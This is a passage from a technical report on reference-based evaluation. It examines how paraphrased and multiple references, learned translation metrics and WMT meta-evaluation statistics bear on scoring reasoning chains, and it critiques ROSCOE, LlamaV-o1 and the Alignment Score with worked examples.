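where the last term counts matches that only the paraphrases supply. Freitag and colleagues found that this term is small, because most sequences that match a paraphrase also match a standard reference.

Suppose a literal system has 45 matches with the standard references and 13 with the paraphrases, with 11 matches appearing in both sets. A more natural system has 40 and 15, with 12 in both. The natural system wins 15 to 13 on the paraphrases alone, but loses 43 to 47 when the two sets are pooled and shared matches are counted once. The standard references determine the pooled result because the literal system's lead on them is larger than its deficit on the paraphrases.

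A second ordinary translation, by contrast, may add matches, but they favor the same style because both translators worked from the same English sentence in the same way. Using both translations instead of only the original one raised the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.75, slightly below the correlation for the second translation alone.

For Facebook's system, the most common four-part match with the standard reference was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrased references, the most common matches were phrases like "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which occurred three times each. Stock phrases depend heavily on sentence structure, so a thorough paraphrase removes most of them and leaves mostly matches in content.

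### Number and diversity

The number of references and their diversity usually rise together, so separating their effects requires a controlled test. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) kept the number at ten. They had a language model rewrite English references either ten times under one instruction, such as "change the voice", or once under each of ten instructions. For single sentences translated from Chinese, BLEU's Kendall correlation was 0.145 with the original reference alone. Ten rewrites under one instruction raised it to between 0.151 and 0.186, depending on the instruction, and the mixture raised it to 0.194. For German and Russian references, a plain request to paraphrase did slightly better than the mixture, which Tang and colleagues attributed to the model's weaker command of those languages.

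In *Towards Multiple References Era*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 40 references for each sentence. This raised the share of system pairs that a variant of BLEU ordered correctly from 74.1% to 79.6%. Discarding near-duplicates, which left fewer but more varied references, raised it again to 81.3%. For single sentences, however, discarding them slightly reduced agreement with human ratings in all three language pairs.

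Zouhar and Bojar also found that unusual references are not always better, though they looked only at single sentences in a small English-to-Czech data set. Translation scholars had written one set of references with great care, often restructuring the sentences to avoid translationese. These references worked slightly less well than those from a good commercial agency. Averaging the scores from several references did help, with most of the benefit coming from the first seven.

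The difference between scoring whole systems and scoring single sentences may explain the conflict with Freitag and colleagues. A heavily reworded reference matches so little of a translation that the score for any one sentence depends on a few chance matches. Over 2,000 sentences these average out, and the bias toward literal systems is gone. They can't average out in a single sentence, so several references are more reliable there than one unusual one.

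Paraphrased references cut every leading system's BLEU score from over 40 to about 15, which did no harm because only the ranking mattered. But someone grading reasoning usually has a single reference solution, and replacing it with an unusual one would shift the penalty to answers that use the usual method. The unusual solution has to be added to the usual one, and the score has to compare each answer with whichever reference suits it best.

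### From new wordings to new methods

The lesson about diversity also applies to reasoning. Suppose that 70% of correct solutions to a problem use method A, 20% use B and 10% use C, and that a reference is fair only to solutions that use the same method. Five references that all use A would cover 70% of the correct solutions, while two references, one using A and one using B, would cover 90%.

Collecting solutions from more people is an unreliable way to get that second method. If each person has a 10% chance of using method C, the chance that five people working independently all use something else is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Freitag and colleagues' linguists made only minor changes until the instructions demanded large ones, and people who write reference solutions probably also need to be told to solve the problem another way. Bawden and colleagues' targeted paraphrases suggest looking for that other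 way among the methods that models actually use.

But the techniques that produced diverse translations have no counterpart in reasoning. A linguist can paraphrase a German sentence without seeing the English original. Dreyer and Marcu's largest networks came from English speakers who worked only from existing English translations. They needed only a good command of English, because the translations already gave them the meaning. Rewording a solution, however, can't turn one method into another. One proof that *n*² + *n* is even uses the fact that it equals *n*(*n* + 1), and rewording that proof will never produce the one that uses the fact that *n*² and *n* are both odd or both even. To get the second proof, someone has to solve the problem again.

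Networks fail for a related reason. HyTER gets its billions of versions by combining phrases it treats as interchangeable, including phrases from different annotators. Steps from two proofs don't combine like that. A program that took the factorization from one proof and the next line from the other could produce "*n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1), and these two numbers are both odd or both even", which is false.

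Extra wordings of the same proof would still help a reasoning score that counts words, but they would add little to one that already compares meanings. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) reports no significant gain for single sentences when COMET, a learned metric that compares meanings, used Freitag and colleagues' additional references.

One technique from translation avoids choosing a method in advance. Bojar and colleagues also used references made by people correcting the output of a machine translation system. On the same 50 sentences, one such reference gave a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for four ordinary ones. An editor changes only what is wrong, so a mismatch is more likely to be an error than a difference in taste. A mathematician could likewise correct a model's solution while keeping its method, and the amount of correction would measure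 how wrong the solution was. But the mathematician would first have to find the errors, which is most of the work of grading, and would have to do so again for every new method.

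## Learned translation metrics and how they are tested against people

Learned metrics, which predict how people would rate a translation, can accept new wordings that no one listed in advance. WMT tests these metrics every year against new human ratings. Its testing methods are as relevant to this report as its results, because anyone who builds a score for reasoning must also check it against experts' judgments.

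### Learning from ratings

COMET is a typical learned metric. Each of its training examples consists of a source text, a machine translation, a reference translation, and the rating a person gave the machine translation. A language model turns the three texts into embeddings, and further layers turn the embeddings into a predicted rating. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the human ratings, usually by minimizing

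$$\sum_i \left(\hat{s}_i - s_i\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the human rating of translation *i* and $\hat{s}_i$ is the prediction.

This formula doesn't reward resemblance to the reference. If raters liked "the panel turned down the plan", the model should give it a high score even though the reference has "the committee rejected the proposal". With enough examples, it can learn that such phrases mean the same thing. But it learns only from the kinds of translation that people have already rated. According to Lavie, COMET-22, the version WMT uses for comparison, learned largely from ratings from the 2017 to 2019 competitions. Its training data therefore contain few translations like those language models now write.

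BLEURT compares the translation with the reference and does not use the source. CometKiwi uses the source and the translation but no reference, though it was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. MetricX-25 comes in versions with and without a reference. Google built it by training Gemma 3, a general language model, on ratings from 2015 to 2023. The training first used ordinary raters' overall scores, then added scores based on errors that experts had marked.

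GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model to judge a translation, so it needs no training on ratings. Its judgments depend on what the underlying model has already learned about both languages, so a stronger model can improve them without new ratings. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) tested versions that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2025 version takes no reference.

Some recent metrics compare translations with each other. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a reference-free model to predict which of two translations is better and by how much. COMETpoly, another entry in the 2025 competition, scores a translation using two other systems' translations of the same text as context. These resemble additional references, except that nobody has checked them.

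### From marked errors to pairs of translations

Meta-evaluation starts with human ratings. The most detailed ratings at WMT use *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which expert translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. A minor error usually subtracts one point and a major error five. Suppose a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" An expert who marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors gives the translation −10.

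Most of the 2025 ratings used a quicker method called *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). Raters mark the errors without naming their types, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

MQM deducts points for errors, not for distance from a reference. A correct translation in unusual words should therefore lose no points, although an expert may still mark a phrase as awkward. This makes MQM a suitable standard for detecting when a metric penalizes valid alternatives, as long as the comparison between metric and expert doesn't discard the relevant cases.

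WMT makes that comparison at two levels. At the *system level*, it averages each translation system's scores over the test set and checks whether the metric and the raters agree on which systems are better. At the *segment level*, it compares scores for individual sentences or paragraphs. The usual system-level statistic from 2021 to 2023 was *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people.

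Ties make the segment level harder. Deutsch and colleagues looked at pairs of translations of the same English sentence into German from the 2022 competition. Experts had given both translations the same MQM score in 53% of the pairs, and in 40% neither translation had any errors. The versions of Kendall's correlation that WMT had used gave metrics no credit for recognizing these ties. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a statistic that does:

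$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They illustrate it with six translations, which make 15 pairs. Higher numbers in the table mean more errors. The correlation is the version of Kendall's tau that WMT used in 2021 and 2022.

| | Scores for the six translations | Pairs right | Accuracy | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
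| Experts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Metric P | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Metric Q | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Metric P makes one mistake, reversing the last two translations. Metric Q gives different scores to four perfect translations and so gets all six of their pairs wrong. The Kendall correlation is nearly the same for both metrics, and three older versions of it from WMT give Q a perfect 1.0.

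Q's mistake is the one that a penalty on valid alternatives would produce. Such a penalty shows up when experts judge two answers equally correct but the score ranks one lower. A statistic that excludes the experts' ties therefore excludes most of the evidence for the penalty.

The new statistic made comparisons unfair because metrics that output long decimals almost never produce ties. COMET-22 gave tied scores to 1.3% of the English-to-German pairs, while GEMBA with GPT-4 gave them to 69.6%. To correct for this, Deutsch and colleagues also introduced *tie calibration*, which treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties and sets the cut-off where the metric's accuracy is highest. WMT used this calibrated accuracy at the segment level in 2025.

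### How sure is the metric?

Whole systems rarely tie, but many differences between them are too small to mean much. Pairwise accuracy still counts every pair as right or wrong. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with *soft pairwise accuracy*, which also accounts for how clear each difference is.

The calculation begins with two systems' scores for the same sentences. A program randomly swaps the two scores for some sentences, as if it didn't know which system had produced which translation, and recomputes the difference between the averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. The share of random differences at least as large as the real one is *p*. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and a value near 0.5 that the scores can't separate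 the two. The program computes *p* once from the human ratings and once from the metric's scores, then averages their agreement over all pairs of systems:

$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(1 - |p_{human} - p_{metric}|\right)$$

Here are four invented pairs:

| *p* from people | *p* from the metric | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
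| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, neither the human ratings nor the metric's scores distinguish the systems. The old statistic counts the tiny disagreement between the ratings and the scores as a complete failure, while the soft version gives it almost no penalty.

Using the soft statistic on data from 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than with the old statistic, which often produced exact ties. For English to German in 2022, the old statistic gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct values.

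No metric should be expected to match human ratings perfectly, because the ratings contain errors. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) therefore recommends reporting an upper limit alongside the results. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) shows how noisy single ratings can be. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points. On average, an annotator's scores agreed with the consensus scores on which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time, even though experts had produced the consensus by revising the annotators' own scores.

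### Learned metrics against BLEU, 2022 to 2026

For several years learned metrics did much better than BLEU. The organizers titled their 2022 report *Stop Using BLEU*, and the top two metrics that year were MetricX and COMET-22. On the English-to-German data, the best reference-based metric ordered 81.3% of system pairs correctly, and the worst 62.6%. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) states that recent WMT competitions have repeatedly confirmed the lead of learned metrics over word matching.

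The lead disappeared in 2025. The table gives results from the 2025 competition, averaged over 14 language pairs, and from the 2026 competition, averaged over eight. The BLEU variant in the table counts sequences of word pieces instead of whole words.

| Score | Uses a reference | 2025 systems | 2025 segments | 2026 systems | 2026 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
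| BLEU on word pieces | yes | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The judge was GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. The system columns give soft pairwise accuracy. The segment columns give calibrated accuracy in 2025 and a correlation of score differences in 2026, so they can't show whether a metric improved.

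At the system level, COMET-22 trailed the BLEU variant in both years. Ordinary BLEU scored 0.770 in 2025, ahead of both COMET-22 and MetricX-25 with a reference (0.727). On individual segments, COMET-22 was slightly behind the BLEU variant in 2025 and somewhat ahead of it in 2026. General language models were the best at comparing systems, but in 2025 they were poor at scoring single segments. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.833 for systems and only 0.352 for segments.

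The 2026 figures, which *Hy-MT3* reprints from the organizers' report, suggest that this weakness is gone, at least for the best models. But a GEMBA variant that used the older Llama 3.3 model scored 0.884 for systems and 0.510 for segments, below the BLEU variant on both.

A likely explanation for the 2025 upset is that some translation systems had used COMET-like metrics in their own training. Such a system learns to produce translations that the metric overrates. When the organizers kept only systems that were unlikely to have done this, mostly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while ordinary BLEU stayed at 0.769. The change of statistic does not explain the upset, because the organizers got almost the same ranking when they recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy.

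Tuning therefore explains all of COMET-22's deficit against ordinary BLEU. It doesn't explain why COMET-22 only matched BLEU, rather than beating it, once tuning was accounted for. The 2025 test also had harder texts, longer passages and more languages than earlier tests. Lavie states that trained metrics do worse in domains they were not trained on and tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little training data. The results fit that explanation, but too many things changed at once to measure how much of the drop came from unfamiliar material.

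### How much a reference helps

Both versions of MetricX-25 start from the same language model, so comparing them is a fairer test of references than comparing COMET-22 with CometKiwi, which makes references look very valuable. MetricX-25 scored 0.727 for systems and 0.539 for segments with a reference, and 0.681 and 0.524 without one. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, scored 0.846 and 0.549 with a reference, and 0.833 and 0.499 without one. Its loss was small for systems and larger for single segments, where a judge has less information.

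The organizers included a control metric that takes only the translation as input, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether the translation is accurate. It scored 0.572 for systems and 0.494 for segments, slightly above the reference-free CometKiwi on both. Much of what reference-free metrics learn from ratings may therefore be how good translations usually look. If so, removing the reference doesn't remove the preference for familiar translations. This possibility also matters for process reward models.

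A poor reference can also lower a metric's agreement with people. In 2025, raters ranked the human reference alone at the top for some language pairs, but only around the middle for English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. BLEU's system-level agreement with people was 0.151 lower in the group with poor references, and COMET-22's was 0.043 lower.

The groups also contain different languages, so these drops don't measure only the damage from poor references. Several small models that don't use references did better in the group with poor references, by up to 0.20, probably because they handle Russian and Chinese better than Icelandic and Estonian, which were in the other group. Still, BLEU dropped where these models gained, and COMET-22 dropped much less than BLEU, as one would expect if learned metrics depend less on the reference's exact words.

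WMT (2026) announced that its reference translations would now come from people correcting machine translations, or from programs that generate several translations and select one.

### Picking the highest score

In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built reference translations automatically and examined the effects of using metrics to select them. They collected translations of 3,277 documents from seven models under various prompts, giving up to 26 candidates per document. They scored every candidate with three reference-free metrics, including versions of MetricX and CometKiwi. For each document, a program then picked the candidate with the best combined rank on MetricX and CometKiwi.

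A language-identification program flagged 154 of the winning translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms that confused Indonesian with Malay, but the rest were real. Of 198 winners that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the metrics scored it higher than correct Kazakh. Once someone had thought to check for the problem, adding a penalty for the wrong language fixed it.

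Across the full pool of candidates, the three metrics' scores correlated closely with one another, at 0.79 to 0.87, so the usual agreement statistics showed little sign of a problem. Kanojia and colleagues attribute the high correlations to how easy it is to separate usable translations from broken ones, much as one gibberish system can inflate BLEU's correlation with human ratings. When they checked the metrics against human scores for the candidates that raters had liked best in 2025, CometKiwi's correlation was only 0.071.

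MetricX did better, at 0.495, but this figure pools seven language pairs. Its average scores were worst for Estonian and Icelandic, which also had the lowest human scores. Part of the 0.495 may therefore reflect differences between languages, which don't help in choosing among translations into the same language.

Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate translations optimizes mildly for the metric, and training a system on the metric does so more strongly. In both cases, the errors that matter are those the metric makes on high-scoring translations, and these errors have little effect on an average over all translations.

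### Two graders

The same thing can happen with a score for reasoning. Suppose experts have checked 1,000 solutions, of which 500 are invalid and 500 valid. Of the valid ones, 450 use a familiar method and 50 an unfamiliar one. Grader A is right about 95% of the invalid solutions and 95% of the familiar valid ones, but accepts only 40% of the unfamiliar valid ones. Grader B is right about 90% of every group. Their expected results are:

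| Solutions | Number | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 500 | 475 | 450 |
| Valid, familiar method | 450 | 427.5 | 405 |
| Valid, unfamiliar method | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 922.5 (92.25%) | 900 (90%) |

Grader A wins by more than two points, although it rejects most of the correct solutions that take an unfamiliar route.

More careful summaries can also fail to reveal this. Deutsch and colleagues recommend looking at tied and untied pairs separately, because a good result on one group can hide a bad result on the other. The equivalent here is to separate valid from invalid solutions, but A and B look almost identical on the valid ones. A rejects 52.5 of the 500, or 10.5%, while B rejects 50, or 10%. WMT's 2026 competition added a similar task, in which a program must decide whether a translation is free of errors. The task is scored with the Matthews correlation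 coefficient, which takes account of all four combinations of right and wrong decisions. A still scores higher on that measure, 0.85 to 0.80.

The winner depends on how many unfamiliar solutions the tester happened to include. If they make up a share *u* of the valid solutions, and half of all solutions are valid, A's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.95(1-u) + 0.40u\right] = 0.95 - 0.275u$$

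This equals B's 0.90 when *u* is about 0.18. A scores higher if 50 of the 500 valid solutions are unfamiliar, but B scores higher if 100 are, even though neither grader has changed.

The remedy is to report false rejection separately for each solution method *m*:

$$\text{FR}_m = \frac{\text{valid solutions by method } m \text{ that the grader rejects}}{\text{all valid solutions by method } m}$$

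This gives A 5% on familiar methods and 60% on unfamiliar ones, and gives B 10% on both. The penalty for unfamiliarity is the difference between the two rates, which is 55 percentage points for A and zero for B. Unlike overall accuracy, these rates don't depend on how common each method is in the sample. Similarly, the WMT organizers set aside the systems that had probably trained on metrics, and found a bias in COMET-22 that the overall result had hidden.

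A fair test should compare familiar and unfamiliar solutions to the same problems, because unfamiliar methods may appear more often on hard problems, where a grader makes more mistakes of every kind. The test also needs invalid solutions that use unfamiliar methods. Otherwise a grader could score perfectly on unfamiliar methods by accepting every solution it could not follow.

The test must also include enough unfamiliar solutions. With 50, A would accept about 20 and B about 45, a difference far too large to be chance. With only five, A would accept about two and B four or five, which proves very little. An ordinary sample of model outputs may well contain no more than five, so testers would have to search for unfamiliar solutions or ask mathematicians to write them.

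## Scores that compare a model's reasoning chain with a preferred chain

Early scores for written reasoning built on metrics that researchers already used for translations and summaries. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted these metrics into 18 scores for *reasoning chains*, which are solutions split into steps. Some of the scores need a reference solution and others don't, so the paper allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

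### ROSCOE with and without a reference

The basic reference-based score turns every step into an embedding and finds the reference step most like it. The measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For step $h_i$ of the model's chain and the steps $r_j$ of the reference, the alignment is

$$a_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, r_j)}{2}$$

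Golovneva and colleagues call the average of these values Reasoning Alignment. The Redundancy score takes the lowest value instead, on the assumption that a step unlike anything in the reference was unnecessary. Missing Step finds the reference step least like anything in the model's chain. A solution that uses another method can lose marks on both, because its steps look redundant and the reference's steps look missing.

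The reference-free scores compare the steps with the problem statement or with each other. One of them uses a *natural language inference* model, which estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. This score drops if any two steps probably contradict each other. Other scores check for repeated steps or bad grammar.

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the suite on worked solutions from six data sets, after damaging half of the solutions by rules such as deleting a step, changing a number or shuffling the order. The undamaged chains were the references themselves, so a reference-based score compared each one with itself and gave it top marks. This made the test far too easy. ROUGE, which counts shared words, separated damaged from undamaged chains perfectly on all six data sets for at least one kind of damage. No chain that counted as correct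 differed from its reference. Shuffled chains counted as damaged, although independent steps can often be reordered without harm. Golovneva and colleagues note that in ProofWriter, one of the data sets, facts and rules can appear in different orders and still lead to the right answer.

In their second, better test, five experts judged 965 chains that language models had written for five other data sets. To compare scores with these judgments, Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' *D*, which works like Kendall's correlation but leaves out pairs that the experts rated the same. The table shows *D* for the overall quality of 200 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

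| Score | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (shared words) | 0.176 | 0.591 |
| BLEURT (learned metric) | 0.160 | 0.487 |
| Best ROSCOE score | 0.322 | 0.806 |

If a score has no ties, a *D* of 0.806 means it orders about 90% of pairs correctly, and 0.322 means about 66%. Even a score that just counts words shared with a reference did much better than the best reference-free score. So references can help, at least for easy problems and the weaker models of 2022.

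Some of that advantage probably comes from the final answer alone, because a reference solution contains the correct number and a chain that ends in a different number will match it slightly less well. Grade-school problems also allow fewer unusual methods than harder ones, so a score that penalized every alternative method might still agree with experts nearly as well on these problems.

The ROSCOE score that reached 0.806 is also more forgiving than the others. It is called Hallucination, and it lowers the mark for a step only if the step resembles neither the problem nor the reference:

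$$1 - \max_i \left[(1 - a_i^{\text{problem}})(1 - a_i^{\text{reference}})\right]$$

Suppose a step from an unfamiliar method has an alignment of 0.9 with the problem statement but only 0.5 with the reference. Redundancy would be 0.5 for this chain if no other step fits worse, and Hallucination would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. The runner-up, at 0.780, also uses the problem statement, while the scores that compare steps only with the reference reached 0.734 at most. The same two scores came first with a second embedding model, but not with the one that Golovneva and colleagues had trained specially on reasoning chains. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a reference may work best when other material can also support a step.

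### Returning to a reference chain

*LlamaV-o1* (2025), which introduced a model of that name and a benchmark for visual reasoning, argues that scoring without a reference was a mistake. A small error can derail a chain whose steps still follow from each other, and a reference-free score may then remain high. The GSM8K results support that argument. The benchmark therefore includes 4,173 reference steps for more than 1,000 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each model's chain with them. It rates ten attributes, most of them named after ROSCOE scores, and the final score is the average of the ten ratings.

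The definitions have changed, however. In ROSCOE, Faithfulness measures how well the steps fit the problem statement, so a valid alternative solution can score well. In *LlamaV-o1*, it measures how well they align with the "source reasoning steps". At least four of the ten attributes now depend on resemblance to the reference chain. If a judge applied these definitions literally and gave a correct but unfamiliar solution 5 out of 10 on those four attributes and full marks on the rest, the average would be 8 out of 10, a loss of 20 points on a 100-point scale. The gap in step scores between GPT-4o and the LlamaV-o1 model is only about 8 points on that scale.

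GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts of the references. People then checked them and corrected over 25% of the data. Here are four of the ten models tested:

| Model | Final answers | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.28 | 76.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.39 | 74.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.16 | 74.08 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 56.49 | 68.93 |

GPT-4o has the highest step score of all ten models but not the most correct answers. GPT-4o mini and LlamaV-o1 are equally accurate, yet GPT-4o mini's steps score 5 points higher. GPT-4o mini may explain its reasoning better, but the gap could also arise if the references were written in the style of OpenAI's models and the judge gave that style higher scores. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

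### How the Alignment Score works

*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an Alignment Score. The score measures how the steps relate to one another within the model's chain and within the reference chain, then compares these two patterns rather than comparing the model's steps with the reference steps.

One of their examples is a chain of three statements explaining why ice floats. The first is that water takes on an open structure when it freezes, the second is that ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and the third is the conclusion that it floats. Three statements make three pairs. For each pair, a natural language inference model gives the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality, and a program computes their entropy:

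$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the model gives one label a probability of 1, and about 1.58 if all three labels are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.57.

The program lists the entropies in a fixed order (first and second statement, first and third, second and third) and divides each by their total, so that they add up to 1. It does the same for the reference. That leaves two lists, *p* for the model and *q* for the reference, which it compares by their *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This measures how far each list is from their average *m*:

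$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The score is (1 − *D*) × 100, so identical patterns score 100.

Language models wrote and rated the reference chains that Wang and colleagues describe as "human-preferred". One model wrote several chains for each question, and a program discarded those with wrong answers. A second model rated the rest for readability, coherence and the size of their steps, and the top-rated chain became the reference. People checked 5% of the results.

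Each prompt also gave the model being tested a worked example for a different question, with an instruction to solve the new problem in the same style and in exactly the same number of steps. The score then appears to use that example as the reference, which is possible only because the formula doesn't compare the content of the two chains. The score would therefore partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to imitate the example.

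The fixed number of steps already excludes many valid alternatives, since another method may well be shorter or longer. The formula can't compare a chain of three statements with a chain of four, because their lists have three and six entries.

### What the results show

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. The reference chains had one to four steps before the conclusion (called 1-hop to 4-hop reasoning). They compared the average scores with accuracy on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge).

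| Model | Average score | 4-hop score | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 76.02 | 70.44 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 78.10 | 72.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.82 | 77.07 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.03 | 77.60 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79.73 | 74.59 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.08 | 74.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| o1 | 81.00 | 78.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
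| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.01 | 82.87 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The reported correlations are 0.88 with MATH, 0.83 with GPQA and 0.87 with MMLU. Dropping both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring model leaves all three at 0.89 or above, so a single bad model doesn't explain these high correlations, unlike those of some translation metrics.

But the averages have two problems. A 1-hop chain has one step and a conclusion, so it has only one pair. Dividing a single entropy by itself gives 1 for both the model and the reference, so every 1-hop chain should score 100 under the published formula. The reported 1-hop averages range from 75 to 82, so the program must have computed something else, at least for these chains. The average column also leaves out the 4-hop scores and is the mean of only the 1-hop, 2-hop and 3-hop scores. Averaging the 2-hop to 4-hop scores instead, because those chains have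 more than one pair, lowers the correlation to about 0.81 with MATH and 0.74 with each of the other two.

Those correlations are still respectable, but they are little evidence of how the score treats valid alternatives, because strong models generally follow instructions better and make fewer mistakes. On 4-hop chains, GPT-4o scored below Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model that does worse on GPQA and MMLU. GPT-4o may have reasoned worse here or organized its steps differently, and we can't tell which from the score.

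Wang and colleagues also used the score to choose among several chains a model wrote for the same question. The usual method, *self-consistency*, takes the answer that most of the chains reach. Choosing the chain with the highest Alignment Score instead raised accuracy on 3-hop questions by 0.57 percentage points, averaged over the eight models, and raised the Alignment Score by 7.99 points.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several chains raises the score whatever it measures, so the 7.99 gain in score is not evidence of better reasoning. Only the gain in accuracy counts as evidence, and it is small. Accuracy fell for two of the eight models, by 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both methods did worse than taking a single chain.

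A second selection method helps show how much of the gain could be noise. It takes the majority answer, then picks the highest-scoring chain that reached it. This can't change the answer unless the vote is tied, so on the same chains it should otherwise be exactly as accurate as self-consistency. Its average accuracy was 0.38 points higher. Most of that difference must come from ties or from sampling different chains, and the 0.57-point gain is not much larger. When Wang and colleagues later tested three newer models, including GPT-5, choosing by Alignment Score raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points over self-consistency, while the score itself rose by almost 8.

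Wang and colleagues also report that higher-scoring chains are more coherent and readable, but the judge was again a language model. It compared chains chosen by the second method with ordinary self-consistency chains. It rated the higher-scoring chain more coherent in 28.5% of cases and less coherent in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. For readability, the figures were 45.5% and 22.5%. The results were similar with other judges and other inference models. However, the prompt had a slot for the name of the method behind each chain, so the judge may have known which was which. The researchers say they used a model to avoid human subjectivity, but this means they did not test on humans their claim that the score tracks human preferences.

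In one of the paper's own examples, however, the judge preferred the ordinary chain to the one with the higher Alignment Score. The question was which animals compete best for resources after a grassland fire, and the answer was those that live underground. The ordinary chain included the step that these animals can reach resources less affected by the fire. The higher-scoring chain had a remark about animals losing their nests instead.

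### Testing the formula

Entropy measures how concentrated the inference model's probabilities are, but not which label is most likely. If the model gives one label a 90% probability and the other two 5% each, the entropy is 0.57 bits whether the likely label is entailment or contradiction.

So the explanation of why ice floats could end with "Therefore, ice sinks in water" and still score a perfect 100 against the correct chain. This would happen if the inference model predicted contradiction for the new ending with the same confidence as it predicted entailment for the original, leaving all the entropies unchanged. In practice the numbers would differ somewhat, but the formula doesn't penalize a contradiction more than an entailment. One of ROSCOE's reference-free scores would have detected the contradiction.

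Dividing each entropy by the total also loses information, because entropies of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 become the same list as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. A chain with tightly connected steps can therefore get a perfect score when compared with one in which every connection is twice as uncertain.

The formula can also penalize correct reasoning. Take this short argument:

1. Vinegar is an acid.
2. Ammonia is a base.
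3. Therefore, mixing them causes neutralization.

The first two steps don't depend on each other, so either can come first. Suppose the entropies are 0.4 for steps 1 and 2, 0.2 for steps 1 and 3, and 0.8 for steps 2 and 3. If a model writes the ammonia step first, the last two values swap, and the list changes from (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.8, 0.2). This assumes that a pair has the same entropy in either order, but real inference models may give different values for the two orders.

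After division by the total of 1.4, the lists are (2/7, 1/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), and their average is (2/7, 5/14, 5/14). The first entry contributes nothing. The other two give

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{7}\log\frac{2}{5} + \frac{4}{7}\log\frac{8}{5}$$

This is 0.199 with base-2 logarithms, which lowers the score from 100 to 80.1, and 0.138 with natural logarithms, which lowers it to 86.2. Wang and colleagues don't specify which they used for this step. Both chains contain the same sentences. The eight models' averages span only 8 points, from 76 to 84, so a harmless change of order can lower the score by more than the difference between Falcon-7B and DeepSeek-R1. The entropies here are invented, and many swaps would lower the score less. Swapping two equal values wouldn't change it at all.

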